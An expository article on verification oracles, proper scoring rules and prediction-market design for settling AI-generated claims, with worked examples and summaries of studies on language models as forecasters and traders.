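# Verification oracles and ground truth in markets for AI-generated claims

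## How a claim is priced and settled

A market in claims pays people, or the AI systems they run, for statements that turn out to be true. Bug bounties, betting markets on elections and tournaments that score forecasters on their record all work this way. The case for extending such schemes to AI output is that a language model can write a proof, a bug report or a forecast in minutes, while a competent person may need days to evaluate it. If the payments make honesty the most profitable policy, a buyer can rely on many claims without checking each one. A verification oracle still has to determine which claims earn the money. The oracle may be a proof checker, an official statistic, a committee, a vote or another language model.

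An AI system might offer three claims for sale: that a theorem holds, with a proof included; that a program has a security hole; and that a policy will lower unemployment.

The theorem is the easiest claim to settle if its proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, because a proof checker (a program that tests every step against the rules of logic) can usually check it within minutes at almost no cost. A proof in ordinary mathematical prose needs a specialist reader, and refereeing a long one can take months. In both cases, the buyer can start checking the proof on the day of the sale, since the truth of a theorem does not depend on any future event.

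A seller who claims to have found a security hole can hand over an input that makes the program misbehave, and the buyer can run it on a spare copy. A simple crash might take an afternoon to confirm. An attack that works only in an unusual configuration takes longer, and engineers sometimes disagree about whether the behaviour counts as a fault. The opposite claim, that the program has no security hole, is much harder to settle because no single run can prove it.

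For the unemployment claim, the buyer can read the official rate for free when the statistics office publishes it in a year or two. But that rate only shows whether unemployment fell, and the claim was that the policy would lower it. To settle the claim, somebody would have to know what the rate would have been without the policy. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, uses policy advice as an example of this problem. Policy-makers are unlikely to get evidence about the option they rejected, so they cannot compare the expert's advice with what happened. Economists can estimate the missing rate from comparable regions or earlier periods, but this requires a research project and would probably lead to a dispute about its assumptions.

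Lehmann sorts information by who gets to observe the truth, and when. A firm that asks its staff about next quarter's demand will see the answer in three months. A detective who questions a witness never will, because the event is over and only the witness saw it. Sometimes the truth becomes known but the reward can't be paid. Employees rewarded after the quarter ends have every reason to put the firm's risk of bankruptcy at zero, because if it does go bankrupt, it will have no money to pay them. Lehmann makes the same point about forecasts of global catastrophe.

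### Ground truth and the oracle that reports it

A claim's ground truth is the fact that makes it true or false, such as whether a program has a security hole. That fact exists whether or not anyone can observe it. The oracle is a procedure that reports on the ground truth, and settlement is declaring an outcome and paying participants according to it. These are easy to confuse, but payments depend on the oracle's report rather than on the ground truth itself.

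In software testing, a test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program behaved correctly. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines ground truth as a conceptual oracle that always gives the right answer. It calls a real oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. In general, no test oracle is both. A market for claims that relies on an unsound oracle pays for some false claims, and one that relies on an incomplete oracle leaves some true claims unpaid. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls the corresponding errors in testing misses, where a faulty program passes, and false alarms, where a program fails although it behaved correctly. Barring bugs in the checker, a proof checker is sound for the formal statement it checks, but it is far from complete because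 it rejects a correct proof that skips an obvious step.

The label "ground truth" often refers to an oracle's report. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested language models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a regulated American exchange where people trade contracts on events, and scored their answers against Kalshi's own rulings. Kalshi's staff check each outcome against a source that the exchange specified in advance, such as a government statistic or a league result, and a review committee decides ambiguous cases. Those rulings are presumably right nearly all the time, but if one was wrong, the test would have counted a model's correct answer as an error.

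Other venues balance speed, cost and judgement differently. Chainlink, a network of computers that copies prices and similar figures onto blockchains, is fast and inexpensive but handles ambiguous questions poorly. UMA, whose rulings settle bets on the site Polymarket, accepts a proposed answer if nobody disputes it within a waiting period of two hours to two days. According to Kota, people dispute about 1.5 per cent of proposals, and the vote that follows takes another two to four days.

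Kota also separates forecasting from settlement, which he calls resolution. Suppose the question is whether the Federal Reserve will raise interest rates before March 2025. In January 2025 a good answer is a probability, and forecasters are judged on calibration, meaning that, over many questions, events they give a 70 per cent chance should happen about 70 per cent of the time. By April 2025 answering the same question is fact-checking, and an answer of 70 per cent means the checker has not finished. Language models do both jobs, though their accuracy at settlement varies a good deal by subject. Both jobs also exist for claims that don't involve a future event. A theorem is already true or false when its proof goes on sale, but traders can still forecast what the proof checker will report.

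The word "oracle" means different things in different fields. In complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how hard problems are, an oracle is an imaginary black box that correctly answers any instance of some problem in a single step, even if no program can solve that problem. On a blockchain, an oracle is a real system that supplies outside data to smart contracts, the programs that run there, because they cannot read it directly. According to *A Lifecycle-Oriented Detection and Defense Framework for Price Manipulation Attacks in DeFi* (2026), the oracle gathers data from several sources, cleans and combines it, submits the result and keeps it up to date. *A Study of Blockchain Oracles* (2020) warns that human panels rewarded for reaching a consensus create the answer as well as deliver it, and that the contract treats whatever it receives as true. A verification oracle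 does the same job as a blockchain oracle, but it can be wrong, like a test oracle, which judges whether a program's output is correct.

### Paying for an honest probability

If the oracle is perfect and the buyer only wants an honest probability from one forecaster, the buyer can use a scoring rule, a formula that turns the reported probability and the eventual outcome into a payment. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) gives the standard definition. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters maximise their expected score by reporting the probability they believe, and strictly proper if any other report lowers their expected score.

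The obvious formula, which pays a forecaster in dollars the probability she gave to the actual outcome, rewards exaggeration. If she thinks a security hole is real with probability 0.8 and reports *r*, her expected payment is 0.8*r* + 0.2(1 − *r*), or 0.2 + 0.6*r*. This is highest when *r* is 1, so she does best by claiming to be certain.

The logarithmic score uses the natural logarithm of that probability instead: ln *r* if the claim proves true and ln(1 − *r*) if it proves false. Scores are negative, and zero is perfect. For the same forecaster:

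- Reporting 0.80 gives 0.8 × ln 0.80 + 0.2 × ln 0.20 = −0.18 − 0.32 = −0.50.
- Reporting 0.95 gives 0.8 × ln 0.95 + 0.2 × ln 0.05 = −0.04 − 0.60 = −0.64.

Exaggerating would improve her score by 0.17 if the hole is real and worsen it by 1.39 if it isn't, which is a bad bet at four to one. Understating her belief also lowers her expected score, to −0.55 for a report of 0.65. The general reason is that, for a real belief *p*, the expected score changes with the report *r* at the rate *p*/*r* − (1 − *p*)/(1 − *r*), which is zero only where *r* = *p*.

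Nobody would accept a payment that is never positive, so the buyer multiplies the score by a scale factor *b* and adds a constant. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, writes the payment for outcome *i* as *a*ᵢ + *b* log *r*ᵢ. Neither adjustment changes the best report. A forecaster who assigns zero probability to an outcome that then occurs owes an infinite sum, so a buyer who cannot collect unlimited debts may prefer the quadratic rule, whose worst penalty is finite. The sign convention can differ in the statistical literature, where most recent work treats a lower score as better, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). The argument assumes that the forecaster cares only about expected money and has no side stake in the outcome.

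A proper rule rewards investigation as well as honesty. Someone who knows nothing about the security hole reports 0.5 and scores −0.69 whatever the outcome. If an afternoon of testing will move her estimate to either 0.8 or 0.2, her expected score rises to −0.50, which increases her expected payment by 0.19 times the scale factor. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, show that better information never lowers the expected payment under any proper rule.

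### A market with one running report

A prediction market gives the buyer a single number, whereas scoring forecasters separately gives many. In the usual design, participants trade a contract that pays one dollar if the claim settles as true and nothing if it settles as false. At a price of 60 cents, anyone who puts the chance above 60 per cent expects to gain by buying, and anyone who puts it lower expects to gain by selling, so people read the price as a probability. But most bug reports interest very few people, so a well-informed trader may find nobody to bet against.

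Hanson's market scoring rule lets people trade without a partner. The market holds one current report on the claim, which anyone may replace. Whoever does so receives the new report's score and pays the previous reporter the old report's score. Each participant therefore earns the difference if the new report scores higher, or pays it if the new report scores lower. The intermediate scores cancel when all the payments are added, so the sponsor who funds the market (Hanson's "patron") pays only the difference between the first and last reports' scores, however many people traded in between.

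With the logarithmic score this becomes the logarithmic market scoring rule, usually LMSR, which a program can run as an automatic dealer. The dealer keeps count of the contracts outstanding on each of *n* possible outcomes, *q*₁ to *q*ₙ. Chen, Fortnow and colleagues (2008), in *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers*, give the two formulas it needs. The cost function is

C(q) = b ln(e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b))

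and the price of outcome *i* is

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ/b) / (e^(q₁/b) + … + e^(qₙ/b)).

A trader who moves the totals from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). Prices always add up to one. A larger *b* makes the market deeper, so a trader must buy more contracts to shift the price by a given amount.

Wang and Yu work through a small example, a market with *b* = 1 on whether a hurricane will make landfall in Florida in 2026. The price opens at 0.5.

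| Trade | Cost | Price of "yes" afterwards | Profit if yes | Profit if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 "yes" | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.38 | −0.62 |
| Buy 2 "yes" | 1.73 | 0.95 | 0.26 | −1.73 |
| Buy 1 "no" | 0.08 | 0.88 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

If the hurricane comes, the dealer pays the three traders a total of about 0.57, which is the score of the last report minus the score of the first (ln 0.88 − ln 0.50). If it doesn't come, the dealer keeps 1.43.

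The same subtraction gives the sponsor's maximum loss. The dealer loses *b* times the logarithm of the ratio of the closing price to the opening price of the outcome that occurred. No closing price can exceed 1, and if the market opens with all *n* outcomes equally likely, each starts at 1/*n*. So the loss cannot exceed *b* ln *n*, which is 0.69*b* for a yes-or-no claim and 2.30*b* for one with ten possible answers. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) points out that the dealer's loss stays bounded even when the traders are perfectly informed.

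Suppose the claim "this program has a security hole" opens on such a market at a price of 0.5. A trader tests the program and correctly concludes that the chance is 0.8. She buys until the price reaches 0.8. If the hole is real, she gains *b*(ln 0.8 − ln 0.5), or 0.47*b*. If it isn't, she loses *b*(ln 0.5 − ln 0.2), or 0.92*b*. Her expected gain is 0.8 × 0.47*b* − 0.2 × 0.92*b*, about 0.19*b*. With *b* at 100 dollars, she pays roughly 92 dollars for 139 contracts and has an expected gain of 19 dollars. If she had pushed the price to 0.95, her expected gain would have been 5 dollars.

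The same number appears on the sponsor's side of the account. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the dealer's average loss, with each outcome weighted by its closing price, as *b* times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between closing and opening prices. The divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and it is 0.19 for a move from 0.5 to 0.8.

If testing the program costs 200 dollars in labour and computing, and no better test is available, no trader will bother to run it unless *b* is above about 1,040 dollars. The sponsor must then be ready to lose up to 720 dollars on a single bug report. That is too much for a trivial bug, but it might be a low price for finding a vulnerability in widely used software.

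The trader in this example did not need to consider what others would do. When traders do, economists usually use the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one for each participant, in which nobody can do better by changing only their own. This is weaker than a dominant strategy, which is best whatever the others do. Chen and colleagues note that honest reporting is dominant in an LMSR market for a risk-neutral trader who considers only the current trade, while for traders who plan ahead it is an equilibrium under a condition on their private information. An equilibrium is stable but not necessarily honest. If two reviewers are each paid ten dollars whenever their verdicts on a proof match, honest reading can be an equilibrium, but so is writing "true" without opening the file. Lehmann therefore recommends using bets and scoring rules rather than comparing reports whenever the truth is available.

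### When the oracle is wrong

Every payment so far has depended on whether the claim settles as true. With a perfect oracle, this is the same as whether the claim is true. If the oracle can err, the formulas still elicit an honest probability, but it is the probability that the oracle will settle the claim as true.

Suppose the security hole is real and the trader knows it because she has watched her own attack work. The oracle is a script that runs the attack in a standard configuration, and from experience she expects it to reject attacks like hers nine times in ten. Under the logarithmic score, her expected score is −4.15 if she reports 0.99, which is close to what she believes about the program, and −0.33 if she reports 0.10. In an LMSR market that opens at 0.5, she therefore does best to push the price down to 0.1, so the buyer sees a price of 10 cents on a hole that exists. Her expected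 gain is 0.37*b*, nearly twice what the earlier trader expected to make by moving the price towards the truth.

Random errors do less damage. If the oracle gets one claim in ten wrong at random, whether the claim is true or false, a trader who believes a claim with probability 0.8 should report 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A buyer who knows the error rate can recover the 0.8 from that report. Wang and Yu describe a surrogate scoring rule that corrects the payments in advance. With errors of one in ten, the trader receives (0.9 × the score for "true" − 0.1 × the score for "false") / 0.8 when the oracle answers "true", and the same formula with the two scores swapped when it answers "false". Her expected payment is then the same as with a perfect oracle, and 0.8 is again her best report. The correction requires errors to be random, so it does not address the trader with the script, who knew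 which kind of claim the oracle gets wrong.

A trader can also cause the wrong answer instead of predicting it. Such attacks are a familiar problem in decentralised finance, where smart contracts lend and trade using prices that oracles supply. Kota cites losses of over 400 million dollars across 41 such attacks in 2022. *SoK* (2021), a survey of the field, distinguishes attacks on the oracle from attacks on the price, which the oracle then reports correctly. In one attack on a price, the attacker drove up the quoted price of a token from Inverse Finance, a lending service, and one block later borrowed other assets against it at the inflated value. More accurate reporting does not protect against someone manipulating the fact itself. Bug bounties have the same weakness, since a contributor who plants a security hole and then reports it will pass any check because the hole exists.

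## When a market settled by the facts rewards honesty

Suppose now that the oracle is sound and a public fact settles every claim. The usual hope is that truth will then emerge as an equilibrium. That could mean any of four things, each more ambitious than the one before:

1. An honest equilibrium exists. If everyone else reports honestly, nobody gains by lying.
2. No dishonest equilibrium pays as well, so participants have no reason to drift into one.
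3. The final price reflects everything the participants know between them.
4. The final price is correct, meaning close to 1 for true claims and close to 0 for false ones.

When reviewers are paid for agreeing, honest reporting can be an equilibrium even though a dishonest equilibrium pays more. Suppose two reviewers each earn ten dollars when their true-or-false verdicts match. If each judges correctly 90 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, honest verdicts match 82 per cent of the time, so each reviewer earns 8.20 dollars on average. If both always write "true", each earns ten dollars. Scoring each report against the facts removes this problem, because a reviewer's pay no longer depends on what the other writes.

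Even when honest reporting is the only equilibrium, the price can fail to reflect what the traders together know. Suppose a program has a security hole only if exactly one of its two modules uses a new message format. Ana maintains one module and Ben the other. Each knows which format their own module uses and thinks the other module is equally likely to use either format. They trade once each in a market that opens at 0.5. Ana's honest estimate is 0.5 whatever format her module uses, so she leaves the price alone. Ben learns nothing from that and leaves it alone too. Either of them would lose money on average by moving it. The price therefore stays at 0.5, even though their combined knowledge is enough to determine whether the hole exists.

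A price can also include everything that anyone knows and still be wrong. Suppose ten testers check a program for a security hole with the same scanner, which never raises a false alarm but misses four holes in ten, and it finds nothing. Because they all used one scanner, their ten clean results are no more evidence than a single result. If the claim that the hole exists opened at 0.5, the correct price is now 0.29. About 29 in 100 such programs still have the hole, and better trading can't reveal which ones. Had the testers used ten different scanners with the same miss rate but independent faults, ten clean results would have justified a price of about 0.0001.

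The case for honest trading depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail: the outcome will become known, no trader can influence it or tamper with the source that reports it, somebody pays for information, and the traders' pieces of information fit together in the right way.

### The outcome becomes known in time

If the outcome never becomes known, the market has no basis for payouts, and a buyer needs a scheme that compares participants' reports with each other. A very late outcome also causes problems.

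Suppose a contract settles in ten years, the market pays no interest on traders' money, and a trader who could earn 5 per cent a year elsewhere believes the claim with probability 0.6. A 60 per cent chance of a dollar in ten years is worth about 37 cents to her today, so she won't pay more than that for "yes". The "no" contract is worth about 25 cents to her, so she won't buy it unless "yes" costs more than about 75 cents. She won't trade at any price between those two. If other traders think as she does, the price could stay at 45 or 70 cents for years, and the buyer would learn very little from it. Paying interest on deposits mostly solves this problem, at some cost to whoever runs the market.

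### Nobody can move the outcome or its source

Some outcomes are cheap to move for a few seconds. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) describes Polymarket's short-term Bitcoin contracts, which pay according to whether the price of Bitcoin goes up or down over a fixed interval. A new five-minute contract opens every five minutes around the clock, and a price from Chainlink settles it. Until 6 August 2026, Polymarket took the starting and final values each from a single snapshot of that price.

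Suppose Bitcoin is a few dollars below its starting value with seconds left, and a trader has bought 50,000 "up" contracts at 20 cents each. If she buys enough Bitcoin to lift the price above its starting value when the snapshot is taken, her contracts pay 50,000 dollars. She can then sell the Bitcoin, and she comes out ahead as long as she loses less than 40,000 dollars buying and selling it. Each fifteen-minute contract ends at the same time as a five-minute one, so a single push can pay on both.

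Polymarket then moved to a lookback window, which it set to 60 seconds for the five-minute contracts on 14 August. If the settlement price is an average over that window, a one-second push has a sixtieth of its former effect, so the trader has to hold the price up against sellers for much longer.

Sometimes the source that reports a fact is easier to change than the fact itself. Polymarket has used an online map from the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, to settle bets on the war in Ukraine. In November 2025 the map briefly showed a Russian advance in the town of Myrnohrad, around the time a bet on the town was due to settle. The institute later said that it had not authorised the edit and had removed it.

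How safe a source is therefore depends on how strong its defences are relative to the money that depends on it. By that standard, a subsidised market on a single bug report is a poor target. With *b* at 100 dollars and an opening price of 0.5, a trader can win at most 69 dollars from the sponsor, plus whatever other traders lose.

A forecaster can also change the outcome without tampering if somebody acts on the forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is above 70 per cent. One type of patient has a 90 per cent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 per cent chance with it.

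If a forecaster puts a patient's chance of dying at 90 per cent, the patient gets extra care, the real chance falls to 20 per cent, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic score is −1.86. A forecast of exactly 70 per cent brings no extra care, so the chance stays at 90 per cent and the expected score is −0.44. No other forecast scores as well, so the forecaster is paid most for the forecast that leads to the most deaths.

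Proper scoring rules give higher expected scores when the outcome is easier to predict. This usefully rewards forecasters for investigating, but it rewards them just as much for making the outcome itself more predictable.

The hospital might instead ask for two forecasts, one with extra care and one without, before choosing between them. But it can score only the forecast for the option it chooses. If the forecaster reports 90 per cent without extra care and 95 per cent with it, the hospital withholds the extra care, and the accurate 90 per cent forecast scores −0.33. Honest forecasts would have led the hospital to provide extra care, and the forecaster would have scored lower, at −0.50.

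Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and subtracting from each one's score the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by making the outcome more predictable, because that raises everyone's score equally before the subtraction. Hudson proves that under suitable decision rules the hospital takes its preferred option in every equilibrium, and that the forecasters are honest about that option. The proof assumes that all of them know the true probabilities, and the supporting experiments use a toy environment. Because every forecaster's expected score in equilibrium is zero, the hospital would also have to add a fee to give anyone a reason to do costly research.

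### Somebody pays for information

The same difficulty affects any market in which traders can only win each other's money. Ostrovsky (2012) remarks in *Information Aggregation in Dynamic Markets with Strategic Traders* that there would be no trading without a source of profits. This remark is based on the no-trade theorem, which Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey published in 1982.

Suppose traders start with the same beliefs, differ only in what they have learned since, and trade only for profit. If someone offers to sell "yes" at 60 cents, sensible buyers will decline, because she would make the offer only if she expected to gain at the buyer's expense. Trade still happens on real exchanges because some people trade to insure themselves, for fun or out of overconfidence. Ostrovsky's main model includes "noise traders", whose random orders allow other traders to profit. Hardly anyone gambles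 for fun on whether a particular library has a memory bug, so a market in such claims needs a sponsor.

Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz described a related paradox in 1980. If prices already reflected everything anyone could find out, nobody could recover the cost of gathering information, so people would stop gathering it and prices would soon stop reflecting it. As long as information is costly, prices must leave some of it out, and the people who gather it profit by trading on what prices omit.

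Hanson's market scoring rule avoids part of the paradox because the sponsor pays whoever moves the price first, even though everyone can read the new price immediately. But the sponsor needs a larger *b* to pay for each additional test. The 200-dollar test in the earlier example earned 0.19*b*. A second test of the same quality and cost, with independent errors, moves the price less on average and earns 0.13*b*, so paying for both raises the required *b* from 1,040 dollars to about 1,580. If the first two agree, a third earns only 0.05*b*, so *b* has to be about 4,400 dollars and the sponsor must be ready to lose over 3,000. A buyer who wants several independent checks of one claim may find it cheaper to hire the testers directly.

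### The traders' information fits together

The scoring rule makes honesty optimal for a trader's current trade. In *Gaming Prediction Markets*, Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues (2009) study traders who return to the market and might therefore gain later by misleading others now.

Whether returning traders stay honest depends on how their information is related. Suppose two testers run scanners with unrelated faults. For anyone who already knows whether the hole is real, one scanner's result doesn't help predict the other's. Statisticians call such signals conditionally independent. Chen and several co-authors showed in 2007 that honest reporting by everyone at every turn is an equilibrium if signals have this property, the rule is logarithmic and the number of trades is finite. The figures above suggest that this is because a tester who waits gives up money, since the first test earns 0.19*b*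 and the second 0.13*b*.

Ana and Ben are in the opposite position. In a slight variation of their example, each module has a 60 per cent chance of using the new format. The market opens at 0.48, the chance that exactly one module uses it. Ana trades, then Ben, then Ana again.

Ana's honest estimate is 0.40 if her module uses the new format and 0.60 if it doesn't. Reporting honestly earns her 0.02*b* on average. Ben can then work out which format her module uses, and therefore the answer, so he earns 0.67*b* by moving the price all the way to 0 or 1. But if Ana leaves the price alone, and Ben infers nothing from this and reports honestly, Ana can work out the answer instead and earn the 0.67*b* on her second turn.

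She could also bluff by reporting 0.60 when her honest estimate is 0.40, which costs her about 0.07*b* on average. If Ben believes her, he pushes the price to the wrong end, and she makes a large profit by pushing it back. Ben would eventually stop believing her, but honest trading is still not an equilibrium, because if Ben expects it, Ana gains by departing from it.

Economists call the two scanner results substitutes, because either one makes the other less valuable, and the two engineers' facts complements, because each is nearly worthless alone. According to *Informational Substitutes* (2017), earlier work showed that the structure of information is crucial to how traders behave. Both structures seem likely in markets for AI-generated claims. Two reviews of the same proof are mostly substitutes. Two weaknesses that an attacker can exploit only in combination are complements, and a trader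 who has found one has good reason to keep quiet.

Bluffing might only delay the release of information. In the 2007 result, trading ends after a fixed number of turns. Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami studied a market with endless turns and independent signals. According to Ostrovsky's summary, they found that honest trading is almost never an equilibrium there, and that no equilibrium is guaranteed to remove all uncertainty after a finite number of trades. Ostrovsky asked where the price ends up if trading continues.

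### Ostrovsky's condition

The answer depends on a property of the contract that Ostrovsky calls separability. The original version of the module example, with even chances, fails the test:

| Ana's module | Ben's module | Contract pays | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old | old | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| old | new | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| new | old | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| new | new | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

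Both traders always expect the contract to be worth 0.5, although it is never worth 0.5. *Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* (2024) gives the general definition. A contract *X* is non-separable if there are some starting beliefs and some value *v* such that

E[*X* | what trader *i* knows] = *v*

for every trader *i* in every state that the beliefs allow, while the actual value of *X* remains uncertain. If no such beliefs exist, the contract is separable. In other words, as long as the value is uncertain, there is some possible state in which at least one trader disagrees with the price.

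Ostrovsky proves that if a contract is separable, its price in every equilibrium converges, as the end of trading approaches, to the value the traders would calculate if they pooled their information. Intuitively, the price can't settle anywhere else, because somebody might then know enough to profit by moving it. If the contract is non-separable, there is an equilibrium, for some starting beliefs, in which the price never converges to that value. *Designing Informative Securities* (2012) explains that the traders in this equilibrium keep reporting the value they all agree on.

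This theorem concerns the third meaning of truth as an equilibrium, and it doesn't require traders to be honest throughout. Ana may hold back or bluff for a while, and a separable contract will still end up at the right price. The theorem applies only if there is an equilibrium. Ostrovsky notes that it isn't clear whether the main model, which allows an unlimited range of trades, always has one, and proves that one exists in a version that restricts the choices.

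Contracts that pay in exactly one state of the world are separable, and so are contracts whose value is the sum of the traders' signals. The module contract pays in two of the four states. A sponsor who suspected the problem could open a second market on whether Ana's module uses the new format. Ana could profit there from her knowledge alone, and once she had traded, Ben could correct the price of the original contract. *Designing Informative Securities* extends the theorem to any finite set of contracts, and this pair passes the test. But the sponsor has to know which extra question to ask, and a buyer who knew that much about the bug might not need the market.

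Exactly even chances are rare. If each module has a 51 per cent chance of using the new format, Ana's estimate differs from the opening price, but with *b* at 100 dollars, her honest first trade earns only two cents on average. Since nobody would bother to trade for that, a market very close to the bad case would probably behave much like it.

The theorem also assumes that traders share starting beliefs and care only about expected money. Galanis, Ioannou and Kotronis (2019) show that separable contracts can fail to aggregate information if some traders have imprecise beliefs and dislike that kind of uncertainty. How much of the traders' information the price reflects then depends partly on the opening price, which the market maker sets without any information. They report the same pattern in an experiment and propose a stricter condition that avoids it.

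*Information Aggregation with Costly Information Acquisition* notes that a contract can switch from separable to non-separable when the traders' information changes. If traders choose what to investigate, a sponsor can't be sure in advance that the contract will be separable.

### Language models as traders

The theory is about traders who want money and have different information. A language model acts to make money only as far as its instructions or training lead it to, and ten copies of one model have much the same information.

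*Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (Todasco, 2025) tested whether play money changes how models forecast. Three models (Grok 4 Expert, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen 3 Max Thinking) predicted whether six other models had answered each of 100 maths and logic questions correctly. In half the runs they only made predictions. In the other half they began with a million coins and staked between 1 and 100,000 on each prediction at even odds. With 5,400 predictions in each condition, the betting runs were right 81.5 per cent of the time and the prediction-only runs 79.1 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.089).

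The stakes were more informative than the predictions. Bets of up to 1,000 coins were right 74 per cent of the time, while bets of 40,000 coins or more were right in 168 of 170 cases. Accuracy also improved faster in the betting runs, rising from 75 per cent in the first round of 25 questions to 87 per cent in the fourth, with feedback after each round.

Much of this may have come from learning which models were strong. Four of the six answered at least 90 per cent of the questions correctly, and the other two answered 22 and 38 per cent. Always betting on the strong four and against the weak two would have been right 86 per cent of the time, which is higher than the overall accuracy of either condition. The stakes were also not a proper measure of belief, because at even odds a model that wants the highest expected balance should bet the maximum on the predictions it is most sure of and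 one coin on the rest. Since there was no market price, the study can't show whether models trade well against each other.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) did use a market with prices in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, traded in an LMSR market with *b* at 100, each starting with 100 dollars. The claims came from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, each with a choice between one right and one wrong answer. The market picked the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single copy working alone. The margins of error overlap, so the market may not have been worse, but it evidently did no better than the single copy.

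The copies tended to be wrong on the same questions. The correlation between two copies' errors was 0.70, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. If *N* forecasters all have error correlation *ρ* with each other, their average is as reliable as that of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent forecasters. For ten copies at 0.70 this is about 1.4. As *N* grows it approaches 1/*ρ*, so a thousand copies also count as about 1.4. Begin and colleagues tried markets of 5, 10, 20 and 40 copies and found no improvement in accuracy.

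They trace much of the correlation to preference training, the stage in which developers train a model to favour the answers that human or automated raters prefer. They compared the open model Tulu 3 before and after this stage. The last column below applies the formula to ten copies.

| Model | Error correlation | Accuracy | Ten copies count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, before | 0.56 | 64.4% | 1.7 |
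| Tulu 3 8B, after | 0.80 | 66.7% | 1.2 |
| Tulu 3 70B, before | 0.47 | 67.9% | 1.9 |
| Tulu 3 70B, after | 0.75 | 78.1% | 1.3 |

The larger model also became much more accurate, and most buyers would rather have one opinion that is right 78 per cent of the time than two that are each right 68 per cent. So preference training makes extra copies less useful, but it doesn't necessarily make the final answer worse.

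The experiment probably overstates the problem somewhat. TruthfulQA collects mistakes that many people make, and models trained on human writing are likely to share them. The copies followed a fixed betting rule, with stated confidence nearly always between 0.9 and 1, whereas the theory assumes that traders maximise profit. Begin and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters. The correlation between models from different developers was lower, at 0.40, so ten of them were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. Giving ten copies different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, reduced the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy.

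Other ways of organising a single model haven't yet shown a clear benefit. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.6 in five arrangements on 100 Polymarket questions, with the same tools and no web search. No two arrangements differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, though 100 questions are too few to rule out a moderate difference.

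Shared errors are most dangerous when traders don't allow for them. Suppose a model's judgement of a bug report is right four times in five, and its copies always agree with it. The first copy moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8. If the second copy takes into account that the first trader was the same model, it correctly leaves the price at 0.8. If it instead treats the price as independent evidence and adds its own, it moves the price to 0.94, and a third copy doing the same moves it to 0.98. The buyer then sees a price near certainty for a claim that still has a one in five chance of being wrong. Disclosing which model made each trade would at least let traders correct for this, and Begin and colleagues suggest that platforms consider it.

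Copies that share their training can still hold different information, and then aggregation works much better. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, had each model submit a probability and a wager, and weighted the probabilities by the wagers. The payment is

*w* × (*s* − *m* − *cw*)

where *w* is the model's wager, *s* is its score under a proper scoring rule, *m* is a benchmark calculated only from the other models' predictions and wagers, and *c* is a constant that discourages large wagers. A model can't change *m* through its own prediction, so for any positive wager its best prediction is its real belief, whatever the others do. If it expects to beat the benchmark by *A*, its expected payment is *wA* − *cw*², which is highest when *w* = *A*/2*c*. With *c* at one half, a model that expects an advantage of 0.2 should wager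 0.2, and a model that expects to do worse than the benchmark should wager nothing.

In one test, eight copies of a medical model called Aloe answered questions about biomedical research, and only one randomly chosen copy received the relevant abstract. A plain average of their predictions was right 67 per cent of the time. Weighting each prediction by the copy's wager raised this to 87 per cent, close to the 88 per cent that a single copy achieves with the abstract. The copies had learned to wager heavily when they had the abstract and almost nothing when they didn't.

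Weighting forecasts by the models' own confidence is less reliable than weighting them by wagers. In a synthetic forecasting task where good evidence often made the copy of the model that received it less certain, confidence weights did worse than a plain average, and wagers did far better than both. The gains from wagering were much smaller for four different models with no private documents. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the wagered forecast was right 86.8 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the best single model, at 87.2 per cent.

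Luo and colleagues froze the models' predictions and trained only a small network that chose the wagers. Because no model could lie, the experiments test only the wagers, and the evidence for honesty comes from the proof. On MMLU, the average payment was negative for all four models, although for two of them the margin of error includes zero. If separate companies ran these models as real services, they would do better to wager nothing unless somebody paid them to take part.

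## Claims that are cheap to check, and what the check misses

Some claims, such as formal proofs and forecasts of official statistics, take very little work to check. Sellers of AI-generated claims will probably favour these, because they are paid sooner and with fewer disputes. It is less obvious what the buyer has bought when such a claim passes the check.

### Four properties of a cheap check

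A buyer can compare checks on four measures:

- Relative cost is what it costs to check a claim, divided by what it cost to produce the claim.
- Delay is the time between the offer and the verdict.
- The coverage gap is the difference between what the check tests and what the claim says. A buyer can estimate its size by asking experts to examine a random sample of the claims that passed and counting the false ones.
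- Resistance is how well the check holds up against a producer who works on passing it and doesn't care about being right. The buyer can measure it with the same count, taken on claims from a producer who has had many attempts.

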